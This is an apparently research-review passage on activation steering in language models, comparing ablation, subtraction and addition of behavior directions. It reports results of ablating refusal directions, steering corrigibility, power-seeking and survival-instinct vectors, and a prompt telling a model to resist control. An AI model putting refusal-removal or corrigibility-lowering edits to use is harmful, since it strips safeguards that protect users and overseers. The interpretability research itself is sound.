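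Dang and Ngo make no claim about addition or subtraction, but the same steps work for h′ = h + αu:

ℓ(h′) = (‖h‖ / ‖h′‖) · [ℓ(h) + √n · (α/‖h‖) · f].

At the last layer, the two edits therefore push the same words up or down and differ only in the multiplier. For subtraction, the multiplier is α/‖h‖, which always has the same sign and varies little if the activations have similar lengths. For ablation, it is −c, which is zero when the activation is perpendicular to the direction and changes sign with the cosine. Ablation thus leaves ordinary text nearly unchanged only if the cosine on that text is close to zero. Edits at earlier layers have no such formula because they still pass through attention, MLPs and more normalization.

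### When ordinary text overlaps the direction

Final-layer activations tend to cluster around one shared direction, far from zero. If m is a unit vector along the average ordinary activation, after scaling each activation to the same length, then any activation is the sum of a part along m and a perpendicular remainder r:

h = am + r.

Its cosine with the behavior direction splits in the same way:

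c = (a/‖h‖)(m·u) + (r·u)/‖h‖.

The second term averages to zero over ordinary text, but the first does not unless the behavior direction u is at right angles to m. The overlap m·u therefore gives ordinary text a nonzero average cosine with u, and ablation disturbs that text even when the behavior is absent. Changing the strength of the edit doesn't make it more selective, because this multiplies the bias on every text by the same factor.

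These are the mean cosines with the refusal direction in four of the models, with the overlap given as a positive number:

| Model | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 | −0.21 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, ablation at the last layer has almost no average effect on harmless requests. In Llama-3.2-3B, it moves the activations for harmless requests toward refusal nearly as far as it moves those for harmful requests away from refusal. This happens because ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, which is almost halfway between the two groups. In that model, ablation barely reduced refusal but substantially changed 44% of the answers to harmless requests.

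Gemma-2-9B has the opposite problem. The cosine is large and positive on both kinds of text, and after ablation half of the model's answers to the test prompts degenerated into repetition. The bias favors the same few words at every step, so if it is large enough, the model keeps choosing them. Dang and Ngo divide the spread of the bias across the vocabulary by the spread of the model's own logits. This ratio was 1.03 for plain ablation on Gemma-2-9B and at most 0.90 in every other case, where an average of 0.6% of answers were repetitive. One model isn't enough to locate a threshold, but the mechanism is plausible, and halving the strength of the edit cut repetition on Gemma-2-9B to 1%.

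This damage barely shows up in exam scores. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points in any of the eight models, although ablation rewrote up to 88% of the ordinary answers in one of them. Rewriting an answer doesn't necessarily make it worse, and a judge that compared edited and unedited answers usually had no strong preference. Repetitive text is more clearly a failure, but automatic judges can miss it. One safety classifier labeled 1.7% of Gemma's repetitive outputs harmful, while another labeled 98.3% of them harmful.

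Offset ablation corrects the average effect on ordinary text but keeps the overlapping direction, so it still disturbs ordinary activations whose component along m is unusually large or small. Dang and Ngo remove the overlap from the behavior direction itself, which they call centering. On three models with a large overlap, the share of ordinary answers that changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with offset ablation than with centered ablation. These edits were all at the last layer, whereas Marshall and colleagues used offset ablation near the middle of the model, where the outcome may differ.

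### Removing an emotion from a story

Ablation was much less effective when Dang and Ngo applied it to emotions. They tested happiness, sadness, anger and fear, using 120 stories for each that implied the emotion without naming it. Each emotion's direction was the difference between final-layer activations on its stories and on stories about the other three emotions. They then asked Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write stories on 40 new topics, with a main character who felt the emotion, and ablated its direction as the models wrote. Another model labeled the emotion each story conveyed. Its label matched the intended emotion in 57% to 93% of stories written without ablation, depending on the emotion.

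The directions seemed sensible, since the happiness direction was associated with words such as "joyful" and "delighted", and the sadness direction with "melancholy" and "loneliness". But averaged across plain, offset and centered ablation, full ablation reduced the emotion's vocabulary by only 17% and changed the share of stories judged to convey the emotion by only 2.9 percentage points.

Stronger edits removed more words but still left most of the emotion. The following results are averages for happiness, sadness and fear:

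| Strength | Emotion words, plain | Judged emotion, plain | Emotion words, centered | Judged emotion, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | −1.1 points | −24% | −3.6 points |
| 2 | −26% | −10.6 points | −43% | −10.8 points |
| 3 | +470% | −21.4 points | −60% | −19.2 points |

Only a strength of 1 is strictly ablation. A strength of 2 reverses the sign of the projection, and a strength of 3 reverses and doubles it, so a projection of 5 becomes −10. At that strength, the centered edit removed 60% of the emotion's words but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points. It also rewrote 53% to 62% of answers to unrelated requests. The 470% increase under the plain edit comes from Gemma-2-9B, which got stuck repeating emotion words.

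Anger hardly changed at any strength. Its direction separated angry stories from the others but did not capture what made them angry. It was associated mainly with closing quotation marks, because angry characters shouted at each other. Ablation removed the dialogue, and the models described the anger in the narration instead. On Qwen2.5-7B, centered ablation at triple strength raised the rate of anger words from 1.56 to 2.51 per hundred, while the share of stories judged angry fell only from 90% to 88%.

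#### A few tokens or a whole text

Dang and Ngo attribute the difference between emotions and refusal to where in the text each behavior is determined. An answer often becomes a refusal in its first few words, whereas a story can express sadness through its plot, setting and characters, so changing an occasional word doesn't remove it. At the last layer, centered ablation changed the model's most likely next token on 70% to 97% of harmful requests, but for emotions it did so at only 5% to 15% of positions in the stories.

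The same reasoning fits the earlier success of ablating a sentiment direction in film reviews, since the classification was a short answer. Sycophancy could belong to either category, because it can affect a single token, as when the model picks a letter in a multiple-choice test, or every paragraph of feedback on a user's essay.

However, refusal can also occur after the opening words of an answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the edit often removed the initial refusal, but the model avoided the request later in the answer. The researchers found a separate direction for this later avoidance, and ablating it alone had no effect.

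The emotion results probably understate what ablation can do, because the edit was made after the final layer. An edit there never enters the attention computations for later tokens, so it can influence the rest of the story only through the words already chosen. The model can still represent a sad story internally while using fewer sad words. Ablation at earlier layers could reach those representations. Subtraction at the last layer would have the same limitation, since it affects the same vocabulary.

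#### Negative strength is not addition

Dang and Ngo also ran their edit at negative strengths to amplify a behavior. This multiplies each token's existing projection, whereas addition shifts every projection by the same amount. At a strength of −1, projections of 5, 2 and −1 double to 10, 4 and −2, while adding 2 would make them 7, 4 and 1. Tokens with a negative projection therefore move further from the behavior, and tokens at zero stay where they are. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) likewise notes that amplification in general can't induce a feature that isn't already there.

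The effect on harmless requests follows the sign of the cosine. On Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary text has a positive cosine, doubling the projection on the refusal direction increased refusals of safe requests from 16% to 91%, counting only fluent answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the cosine is negative, refusals fell slightly, from 7.2% to 6.4%. Adding the direction itself would have pushed both models toward refusal.

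Amplifying emotions had some effect. At a strength of −2, stories requested without a specified emotion became up to 27.5 points more likely to convey the amplified emotion. This figure isn't comparable with the 2.9-point change from ablation, because it is a maximum and comes from different prompts and a stronger edit.

### Personality traits

Addition and subtraction also worked more reliably than ablation on personality. *Not Neurotic Enough!* (Sheta, presented at ICML 2026) compares methods for editing the Big Five traits in small Llama chat models. Shifting activations along a difference in means was the only method that reliably strengthened and weakened all five traits. Directional ablation and steering with a direction from a trained classifier gave partial control at best. Agreeableness and extraversion were the easiest traits to change. Neuroticism was hard to change in either direction,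 although the nervous vector worked well when Feng and colleagues added it to Qwen2.5.

*The Steerable Self*, an earlier abstract of the study, reports that addition raised trait scores by about 25% at the best layer. Ablation and classifier-based steering produced no reliable change, though they seemed to work best at the same layers.

This is evidence against treating the edits as interchangeable, but part of the contrast follows from their definitions. Ablation has no opposite, so ablating exactly opposed directions for high and low extraversion would give the same result and could not both raise and lower the trait. Ablation's weakness at suppressing traits is more informative, and it agrees with the emotion results, since a personality usually shows throughout an answer.

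### Why ablation can fail when addition works

A direction can be enough to produce a behavior even if the model normally produces it mainly by other means. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) studies this with knowledge abstention, where a model declines to answer because it doesn't recognize a person or thing. In a Llama model, the direction was nearly enough to induce abstention, but removing it at the token for the unfamiliar name reduced abstention by only 0.07. A Gemma model showed the opposite asymmetry. According to the paper, published steering experiments add vectors about twice as long as the residual stream, which can change the behavior through computations that normal text never triggers.

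Redundancy is another reason. Suppose three directions each contribute 2 points to a behavior score, and later layers add them up. Ablating one direction lowers the total from 6 to 4. Subtraction can push that direction's contribution down to −4, which brings the total to zero. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used steering rather than ablation for this reason when investigating the features behind a model's personas, because ablating one of several redundant features can make it look unimportant. However, such a subtraction leaves an unusually low value on one direction, which may disturb the text in other ways.

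Later layers can also compensate for an edit, which is called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this compensation is always present and grows in proportion to the change, rather than switching on when a component is removed. If that's right, a larger subtraction would trigger more compensation but still have a larger net effect. The paper also notes that the data determine the size of an ablation, so each ablation gives only one point on a response curve. A fair comparison would measure how far ablation shifts the average projection, then subtract that amount at the same layers and tokens. Any remaining difference would come from how the edits treat individual tokens. Arditi and colleagues didn't match their edits this way.

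An ablation can fail for a simpler reason: if the model doesn't show the behavior in the first place, removing the direction can't lower the score. *The Pain Axis* (2026), which looks for representations of pain in language models, gives this as a reason for caution about its own ablation results, because its models expressed no distress on neutral prompts. It also found that ablating a different direction at each layer reduced the measured projection by only about 40%, so it is worth checking that the projection is gone before concluding that a direction doesn't matter.

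Ablation can also work well outside refusal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested it on "derailing", a divergent mode of response, by ablating one direction throughout an 80-layer model. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one run and from 23 of 50 to 5 in another. When a random direction was ablated instead, 19 and 23 responses still derailed, even though the wording of most responses changed. This control makes the result unusually good evidence that a particular direction accounts for much, though not all, of the behavior.

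### When to subtract and when to ablate

Ablation is the better first choice when the behavior is common, one direction accounts for most of it, and ordinary text has a projection close to zero. It can then reduce the behavior as much as subtraction does, with a small fraction of the increase in loss. If the projection of ordinary text is far from zero, offset ablation or a centered direction is safer than plain ablation, and a low score on the behavior is not enough to show that the edit worked, because the generated text may have collapsed.

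Subtraction is more promising when the behavior remains after ablation has removed the component. Its coefficient can keep increasing, which helps with redundant directions and with traits that appear throughout a text. The personality results support this, though they cover only small models. However, subtraction also shifts text that needed no correction, including text where the projection was already low.

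A compromise is to ablate only positive projections, which changes 5, 2 and −1 to 0, 0 and −1. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors on Gemma models to produce a concept when added and suppress it when ablated this way. They then tested suppression by subtracting the vectors, on prompts that encouraged the model to mention the concept. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines suppression, fluency and following instructions, the 12B model scored 1.04 with these vectors and 0.91 with vectors trained only to produce the concept. The smaller Gemma 2 models scored slightly lower with the new training.

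Telling the 12B model to avoid the concept scored even higher, at 1.30. But subtraction did better than prompting when users told the model to ignore its instructions, scoring 0.87 against 0.43 for the best prompt. That test used rules such as formatting requirements instead of concepts. Wu and colleagues didn't report one-sided ablation as a separate edit during generation, so its advantage over subtraction during generation is still a prediction.

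The side effects of constant subtraction matter more in long answers. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted a direction for checking an answer from several perspectives at every step of a reasoning model's output. The model made 9 such checks per response instead of 13, and its responses became 14% shorter. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 46.67% to 43.33%. The drop equals one problem in 30, so it could easily be noise, but some of the removed checks may have been useful. Ablation could also remove useful checks, since standard ablation, like constant subtraction, is applied at every step. Avoiding this would require a way to choose when to edit.

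## How later layers respond to an edited activation

For AI coordination and survival instinct in Llama 2, adding the direction still had a much larger effect than subtracting it after the scores were converted to log-odds. The scoring scale can't explain this difference, so the cause is probably in the layers between the edit and the output. These layers contain thresholds and normalization steps, they can respond nonlinearly to an edit, and some of their components may partly undo the edit.

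If a floor effect causes the asymmetry, addition and subtraction may change later activations equally, with only the score changing unequally. If a nonlinear layer causes it, the later activations also change by unequal amounts, as does an unbounded score such as the difference between two logits.

### Thresholds

Take a unit in a later layer that computes max(0, a − 2), where a rises with the projection on the behavior direction. If a is normally 1, the output is 0. Adding 3 to a brings the output to 2, while subtracting 3 leaves it at 0. The result depends on where a starts:

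| Default a | Unedited output | Change after +3 | Change after −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | +3 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | +3 | −3 |

When the unit's input is far below the threshold, neither edit changes its output. When the input is well above the threshold, the unit is linear and both edits change its output by the same amount. In between, addition has the larger effect. If the unit promotes the behavior, a threshold like this can never make subtraction the stronger edit.

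Subtraction has a larger effect than addition when it activates a unit that suppresses the behavior. Suppose a unit computes max(0, −a − 2), and its output lowers the behavior score. If a is normally −1, subtracting 3 raises the output from 0 to 2, while adding 3 leaves it at 0. A model trained to avoid a behavior may well contain many such units, so we can't infer from the existence of thresholds whether adding or subtracting has the larger effect on the whole model.

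Neurons in real models have softer thresholds. The Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* all use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's output is the product of a linear function of its input and a gate. The gate is close to zero for large negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. With SiLU, which three of the four models use as the gate function, an input of −1 gives a gate value of −0.27. Adding 3 to the input raises that value by 2.03, and subtracting 3 also raises it, by 0.20.

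### Features that cannot fall below zero

Researchers often study activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of features. Each feature has a direction and a strength, which is never negative and is zero for most features on any given token. Suppose the sycophancy feature has a strength of zero on some token. There is no sycophancy to remove, so subtracting 5 along the feature's direction adds a vector of length 5 that the model wouldn't normally produce. Later layers may ignore this vector or react in some unrelated way.

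A whole behavior direction is more complicated, because it contains features of both signs. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, examined a corrigibility vector for Google's Gemma 2 2B, built from 340 pairs of prompts, one with the behavior and one without. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on prompts without the behavior. Adding the vector therefore pushes about half of these features up and the rest down, and subtracting it does the reverse.

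Adding and subtracting the direction have different effects on text that lacks the behavior. Addition can switch on features for the behavior and switch off features for its absence. Since few features for the behavior are active in such text, subtraction mostly pushes the features for its absence above their usual strength.

Moving against one feature can also activate another. Mayne and colleagues found that feature 14004 was active mainly on the prompts without corrigibility. Its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt. Moving 10 units against feature 14004 therefore means moving 8.2 units along feature 3517, and the autoencoder gave feature 3517 a positive strength when it decomposed the corrigibility vector. Adding corrigibility has this side effect because it means moving against feature 14004. Subtracting a behavior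 would have the same problem with features that are active mainly when the behavior is present.

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations, but the model's later layers don't use its features. A feature strength of zero also doesn't mean that the activation has zero projection onto the feature's direction. On random text, activations had strongly negative projections onto the direction of feature 4888, and the autoencoder had learned to add 86.2 to bring the feature's strength back to about zero. When Mayne and colleagues decomposed the corrigibility vector by itself, feature 4888 had a strength of 95, but it had a strength of 89 for a vector of zeros, so little of that strength came from the corrigibility vector. Studies that use an autoencoder to examine subtraction should therefore decompose the full activation before and after the edit.

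A floor effect depends on the baseline score, while a threshold effect depends on which units are active. A researcher could test which one causes the asymmetry by comparing subtraction on two sets of prompts with the same baseline log-odds, where the behavior's features are active in only one set. Subtraction should work better on the prompts with active features if thresholds are the cause, and equally well on both sets if a floor is.

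Nobody seems to have run this test, but one result in Llama 2 13B comes close. A system prompt telling the model to resist control weakened the effect of adding the corrigibility vector and strengthened the effect of subtracting it. A floor effect can't explain this, since the prompt barely changed the baseline. A simple threshold doesn't explain it well either, because a prompt that discourages corrigibility should leave less of it to subtract.

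### Normalization

Before each attention layer and MLP, most current models rescale the activation to a standard length. *Angular Steering* (2025) gives Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 as examples, and argues that the direction of an activation therefore matters more than its length. If an activation has projection p on the behavior direction and a component of length q at right angles to it, the normalized projection is

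p / √(p² + q²).

This is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the behavior direction. With q = 10, a shift of 10 has these effects:

| Default projection | Normalized projection | Change after +10 | Change after −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.29 | +0.86 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| +3 | +0.29 | +0.51 | −0.86 |

Normalization favors addition when the default projection is negative and subtraction when it is positive. If the projection starts at −3, adding 10 takes it to +7 and turns the activation by 52 degrees. Subtracting 10 takes it to −13 and turns the activation by only 36 degrees, because much of the shift lengthens the activation. Directional ablation always leaves the activation at 90 degrees to the direction, which here turns it 17 degrees toward the behavior.

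Normalization also shrinks the rest of the activation. The component at right angles to the behavior direction, which carries the other information about the text, has a normalized length of 0.96 before the edit, 0.82 after addition and 0.61 after subtraction. When the default projection is negative, subtraction should therefore damage the text more than addition does, while changing the behavior less. The coherence results of Izawa and colleagues conflict with this prediction, unless their default projections were positive.

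Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering coefficient α grows in either direction, the prompt's effect shrinks toward zero and the logits approach those for the normalized steering vector or its negative. In their experiments with real models, the loss on ordinary text levelled off at large positive and negative coefficients, as expected from this result.

Before that point, the probability of an individual token can rise and then fall. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed, most tokens become more likely up to some coefficient and less likely beyond it, while a few keep becoming more likely. Real models showed the same pattern. When the researchers steered strongly toward joy, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". At negative coefficients, the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the concept rose and fell in the same way.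 A score that depends on a few words could therefore weaken under strong steering in either direction.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) also provides direct evidence that a normalization step can limit steering. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained to improve reasoning were less effective at layers 23 and 24 than at neighboring layers. Inserting the layer-24 vector just after the normalization step at the start of layer 25 removed most of this shortfall. The experiment didn't compare positive and negative coefficients.

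#### Rotation and length

An ordinary shift changes both the angle and the length of an activation. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated these effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity at a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

Classifiers trained to detect truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B were 81.6% accurate when given the full activation, 81.1% when given only its direction and 53.8% when given only its length. Results were similar for the other models and concepts, so the activation's direction carries nearly all of the information about the concept.

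They then calculated how much to add to each token to reach a chosen cosine. If the activation has length r and cosine c, reaching a cosine of γ takes

α = r[γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c].

The formula also works for negative targets. In the example with a default projection of −3, raising the cosine by 0.5 takes a coefficient of 5.2, while lowering it by 0.5 takes −9.8. A researcher who tests +5 and −5 therefore changes the normalized activation much less with the negative coefficient.

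The length of an edited activation can affect fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva compared edits that reached the same cosine but differed in the activation's final length. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer than the original cut the rise in perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the steered concept changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for other information. Another possible reason is that later layers add outputs of roughly fixed size, so each addition changes a longer activation less.

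When an activation's default projection onto the direction is negative, subtracting the direction makes the activation longer, and this extra length could offset some of the damage from subtraction. But the effect may be small at ordinary steering strengths. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector and then restored the activation's original length, the results hardly changed.

Aparin and Gaintseva's method could provide a good test of whether normalization causes an asymmetry. If it does, the asymmetry should shrink when both edits change the cosine by the same amount. If a floor causes it, matching the cosine changes shouldn't reduce it. They tested only positive targets, from 0.1 to 0.7, so they haven't run this comparison.

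In Dang and Ngo's last-layer results, the average cosine between ordinary requests and the refusal direction was negative in Llama-3.2-3B, close to zero in Qwen2.5-7B and positive in Gemma-2-9B. Normalization should therefore favor addition in Llama, make little difference in Qwen and favor subtraction in Gemma.

### Curvature

A smooth response curve doesn't need a threshold to be asymmetric. Near a coefficient of zero, we can expand it as

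f(α) = f(0) + f′(0)α + ½f″(0)α² + …

Substituting this into the measure of asymmetry, A(α) = [f(α) + f(−α)]/2 − f(0), cancels the linear term, the cubic term and every other odd power. What remains is

A(α) = ½f″(0)α² + terms in α⁴, α⁶ and so on.

For small coefficients, the asymmetry comes from the squared term. Addition has the stronger effect when the response curve bends upward at the baseline, and subtraction has the stronger effect when it bends downward. If the curve flattens equally at both ends and its midpoint is at the baseline, there is no asymmetry, however strongly it flattens.

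In the earlier example of a behavior with a baseline log-odds of −3, a shift of 2 in each direction gives an asymmetry of 9.0 percentage points, and the squared term alone gives 8.2. Halving the shift to 1 reduces the squared term to a quarter but the effect of steering only to roughly half, so weaker steering looks more symmetric. A hard threshold produces a different pattern, because the unit in the first example doesn't respond until a has risen by 1. Measuring a difference between logits at several small coefficients could distinguish a threshold from smooth curvature, and using logits would rule out a floor.

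In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the loss on ordinary text has no linear term in the steering coefficient, because training has already minimized it. The squared term is half the variance, across likely next tokens, in how strongly the vector favors each one, so a vector that favors them all equally doesn't raise the loss. A behavior score isn't normally at a minimum, so for small enough coefficients its linear term outweighs the squared one, and adding and subtracting the vector have opposite effects.

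#### Sharp and flat directions

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the curvature of a loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the steering vector moves in different directions. The loss is the negative log-probability of one token that signals the behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The paper tests four behaviors at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, making 36 cases.

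Some directions were clearly much more curved than others. The sharpest direction found was 50 to 3,727 times as curved as the flattest, depending on the case. The exact ratios are unreliable, because one rose from 766 to 1,488 when the estimation ran for longer.

These numbers don't measure the asymmetry between addition and subtraction. Azizi and colleagues calculated the curvature with the steering vector already added, while A depends on the curvature at the unedited activation. Their loss also curves by itself. With a coefficient of 1, they split the curvature into two parts, averaged over prompts:

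H = JᵀSJ + Σⱼ gⱼHⱼ.

J contains the rates at which the logits change with the activation, and S is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, which comes from softmax. Hⱼ is the curvature of logit j as a function of the activation, and gⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to that logit. If the later layers were linear, every Hⱼ would be zero, but JᵀSJ would remain. According to Azizi and colleagues, JᵀSJ is typically the larger part of the curvature. Much of the curvature they measured may therefore come from the scoring scale.

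Measuring effects in log-probability also biases the comparison. For a behavior that starts at a log-odds of −3, adding 2 to the log-odds raises the log-probability by 1.74, while subtracting 2 lowers it by 1.96. Subtraction therefore appears stronger, even though addition produces the larger change in percentage points.

In steering experiments, removing the 15 sharpest directions from each difference-in-means vector took away only 1% to 5% of its squared length, but the cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 comparisons on generated text. On one layer of Mistral 7B, it raised the sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97.

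Azizi and colleagues also steered with only the sharp part of each vector, and found that 53% to 100% of prompts moved the wrong way. They conclude that sharp directions reverse behavior. The evidence is weaker than those rates suggest, because random directions also moved 60% to 86% of prompts the wrong way in most cases. They also scaled the sharp part up to the full length of the original vector before the test, which exaggerates the effect a small component has in practice.

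The researchers wanted the models to correct users' misconceptions, but adding the difference-in-means vector generally made the answers less honest. If the effect were linear in α, subtracting the vector would have made them more honest, but in 6 of 10 cases subtracting it scored even lower than adding it. Both signs apparently reduced honesty in at least some of these cases, as we would expect when even powers of α outweigh the linear term.

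A floor effect can't produce this pattern, but general damage to the text could. The coefficient of 3 was well beyond the small values where the squared term is a good approximation, and honest corrections are easy to disrupt. In a refusal test with negative coefficients, the cleaned vector again had a larger effect than the original. This suggests that sharp directions interfere with steering under either sign, rather than favoring one sign.

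#### Curved activation spaces

Apart from any curvature in the response, activations may lie near a curved surface. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 10, with the average for text without the behavior 60 degrees from the average for text with it. The difference between these two points is a vector of length 10. Adding it to the point without the behavior gives the point with the behavior, which is on the circle. Subtracting it instead gives a point 7.3 outside the circle. If the model starts at the point with the behavior, subtraction gives a point on the circle and addition gives one outside it.

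In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such curvature in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. They trained several autoencoders on activations for each concept. For 500 random pairs of activations, they used the autoencoders to estimate the shortest path that stays close to the data, then divided its length by the straight-line distance. In a flat space this ratio would be close to 1. They found that many pairs had much higher ratios and that the pattern differed between concepts such as power-seeking and corrigibility.

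This shows that a straight line can leave the region where activations normally lie, but f(α) may still be linear, because later layers could respond linearly even to unusual activations. The estimate also depends on the autoencoders, and by design the method lengthens paths through regions where their outputs differ.

Raval and colleagues then developed a method that steers along a curve. It maps each activation to a space of quadratic or cubic combinations, adds a fixed shift there and maps the result back. The size and direction of the edit therefore depend on where the activation starts. These are some of the largest increases they report in the probability of choosing an answer that shows the behavior, or in a judge's trait score:

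| Behavior and model | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, Llama | +16% | +47% |
| Corrigibility, Llama | +21% | +17% |
| Corrigibility, Phi | +2.1% | +93.4% |
| Rudeness, Llama | +85.7 points | +26.1 points |
| Rudeness, Phi | +61 points | +100 points |

The curved method did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, worse in 5 and equally well in 1. Its advantage was clearest on multiple-choice behaviors. On open-ended traits it did better in 3 comparisons and worse in 4, so a curved path isn't generally better.

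All of these results concern increasing a behavior. If curved geometry explains weak subtraction, following the curve should improve subtraction on an unbounded score, and improve it more than addition. If a floor effect explains it instead, a better path wouldn't change the limit. Raval and colleagues don't report this comparison, although their method would allow it.

### Compensation by later components

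*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported an early example of self-repair in a model recalling facts. When the researchers knocked out one attention layer, another attention layer had a larger effect on the answer.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked at individual attention heads on a much wider range of text. Many later layers compensated for a missing head, but the repair was incomplete and varied a lot. Part of the repair came from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components write. When the head's output is gone, these neurons erase less, so the total changes by less than the head's own contribution. Both studies used ablation, so neither shows what happens after subtraction.

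*Every Ablation Is a Dose* provides a newer test that does go past ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu gave four models pairs of statements that differed only in one fact, such that one statement was true and the other false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the signal for the verdict. They then set these neurons to a series of values:

| Dose | Value of the neurons |
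|---|---|
| +1 | Their normal value for the statement |
| 0 | Halfway between their values for the true and false statements |
| −1 | Their value for the opposite statement |
| −3 to −7 | Further in the same direction |

A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, much like offset ablation. Negative doses reverse the difference, much like subtracting too much, although the size of the shift varies between pairs of statements.

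The researchers tested 81 later components whose strongest associations included words about truth or falsity. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which oppose the signal from the edited neurons, and 16 passed the signal on. As the dose fell, the counterweights opposed the correct verdict less and eventually began to support it. One counterweight in Gemma 2 9B went from lowering the logit difference by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. Compensation therefore occurs after subtraction-like edits as well as after ablation.

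Between doses of +1 and −1, the response was close to linear. The researchers fitted a line to each component's response at three doses and used it to predict the response at two others, with a median error of 9% of the component's range. Rescaling by the final normalization step, which earlier work had credited with part of self-repair, accounted for at most 4.5% of the change they checked.

Linear compensation by later layers weakens adding and subtracting by the same proportion, so it can't cause an asymmetry between them. Suppose an edit directly changes the score by 1 point per unit, and later layers cancel 0.4 points of that. Adding 10 units then raises the score by 6 points, and subtracting 10 units lowers it by 6.

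An asymmetry appears if the counterweights have thresholds. If they are inactive by default and respond only when the signal rises, adding 10 still raises the score by 6, but subtracting 10 lowers it by the full 10. If they are active by default, subtraction can reduce their activity only to zero. In both cases, the counterweights offset a smaller share of a large subtraction than of a large addition. The response also levelled off in the experiment beyond a dose of −1, which would have the same effect.

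Compensation of this kind therefore favors subtraction, while the results for rare behaviors in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 mostly favor addition. Compensation may still explain why some edits are weak overall. But it's a poor explanation for why subtraction is weaker than addition, unless a model has other components that restore a behavior more readily than they suppress it.

A researcher could check this by recording the projection on the behavior direction at every layer after the edit. If later components undo a subtraction, the projection should drift back toward its default. Under a floor effect, the projection can stay low while the score doesn't change. The researcher could also hold the later components at their unedited outputs, so that they can't respond to the edit, and see whether the asymmetry in the logits disappears. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* used a related method for a one-word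 verdict, but its doses never went above the normal value, so it has no results for addition. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for a behavior such as sycophancy in longer answers.

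## What the negative end of a direction represents

Subtracting a sycophancy vector could make a model blunt, the opposite of sycophantic, or merely neutral. It could also change something that has little to do with flattery. The outcome depends partly on which texts the researcher used to compute μ₋, the mean activation without the behavior.

Suppose flattery and blunt criticism lie along two separate directions, at right angles to each other. Neutral text averages 0 on both, flattering text averages 6 on the flattery direction, and critical text averages 6 on the criticism direction. Three edits would move neutral text as follows:

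| Edit | Flattery | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract (flattering − neutral) | −6 | 0 |
| Subtract (flattering − critical) | −6 | +6 |
| Add (critical − neutral) | 0 | +6 |

The first edit adds no criticism, because no critical text went into the vector. It only lowers flattery below its level in neutral text, and the researcher has no examples of what the model should write at that lower level. The second edit adds criticism but lowers flattery as much as the first does. Only the third edit ends at the average of the critical texts, so a researcher who wants the opposite of a behavior should probably build a vector for that opposite and add it.

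The choice of contrast matters less if flattery and criticism are two ends of one line. If their averages were +6 and −6 on that line, all three edits would move the model towards criticism.

Panickssery and colleagues contrasted each behavior with its opposite, and Feng and colleagues contrasted prompts that encouraged a trait with prompts that discouraged it, so both had examples of opposing behavior at the negative end, where Izawa and colleagues had only neutral text. Feng and colleagues found that vectors for opposing traits pointed in strongly opposed directions. Their method partly guarantees this, since a prompt that discourages carelessness produces much the same answers as one that encourages dependability, so the result is only limited evidence that personality traits lie on a line.

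The examples in a contrast may also not show the behavior their labels suggest. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, criticize vectors built from the letters of multiple-choice answers. In one example, they asked Llama 2 whether to keep a discovery of buried gold secret, appended the letter of the wealth-seeking answer, and added the wealth-seeking vector. The model's continuation recommended against keeping the gold. The activation at the letter may therefore represent the answer the model has just read, rather more than the answer it is inclined to give.

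In a small exploratory experiment on Gemma 2 2B, both ends of the vector had clear examples, with a car salesman who spins flaws as features at the positive end and an honest mechanic at the negative end. Subtracting the vector tended to produce dry, accurate answers, even when the prompt asked for a nasty recruiter who rejects everyone. Adding it produced theatrical sales talk and then incoherence, rather than subtle spin. This is weak evidence because the vector came from only five pairs of prompts, the experimenter labeled the answers by eye, and the only control was one random vector.

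### Reversing what a model learned

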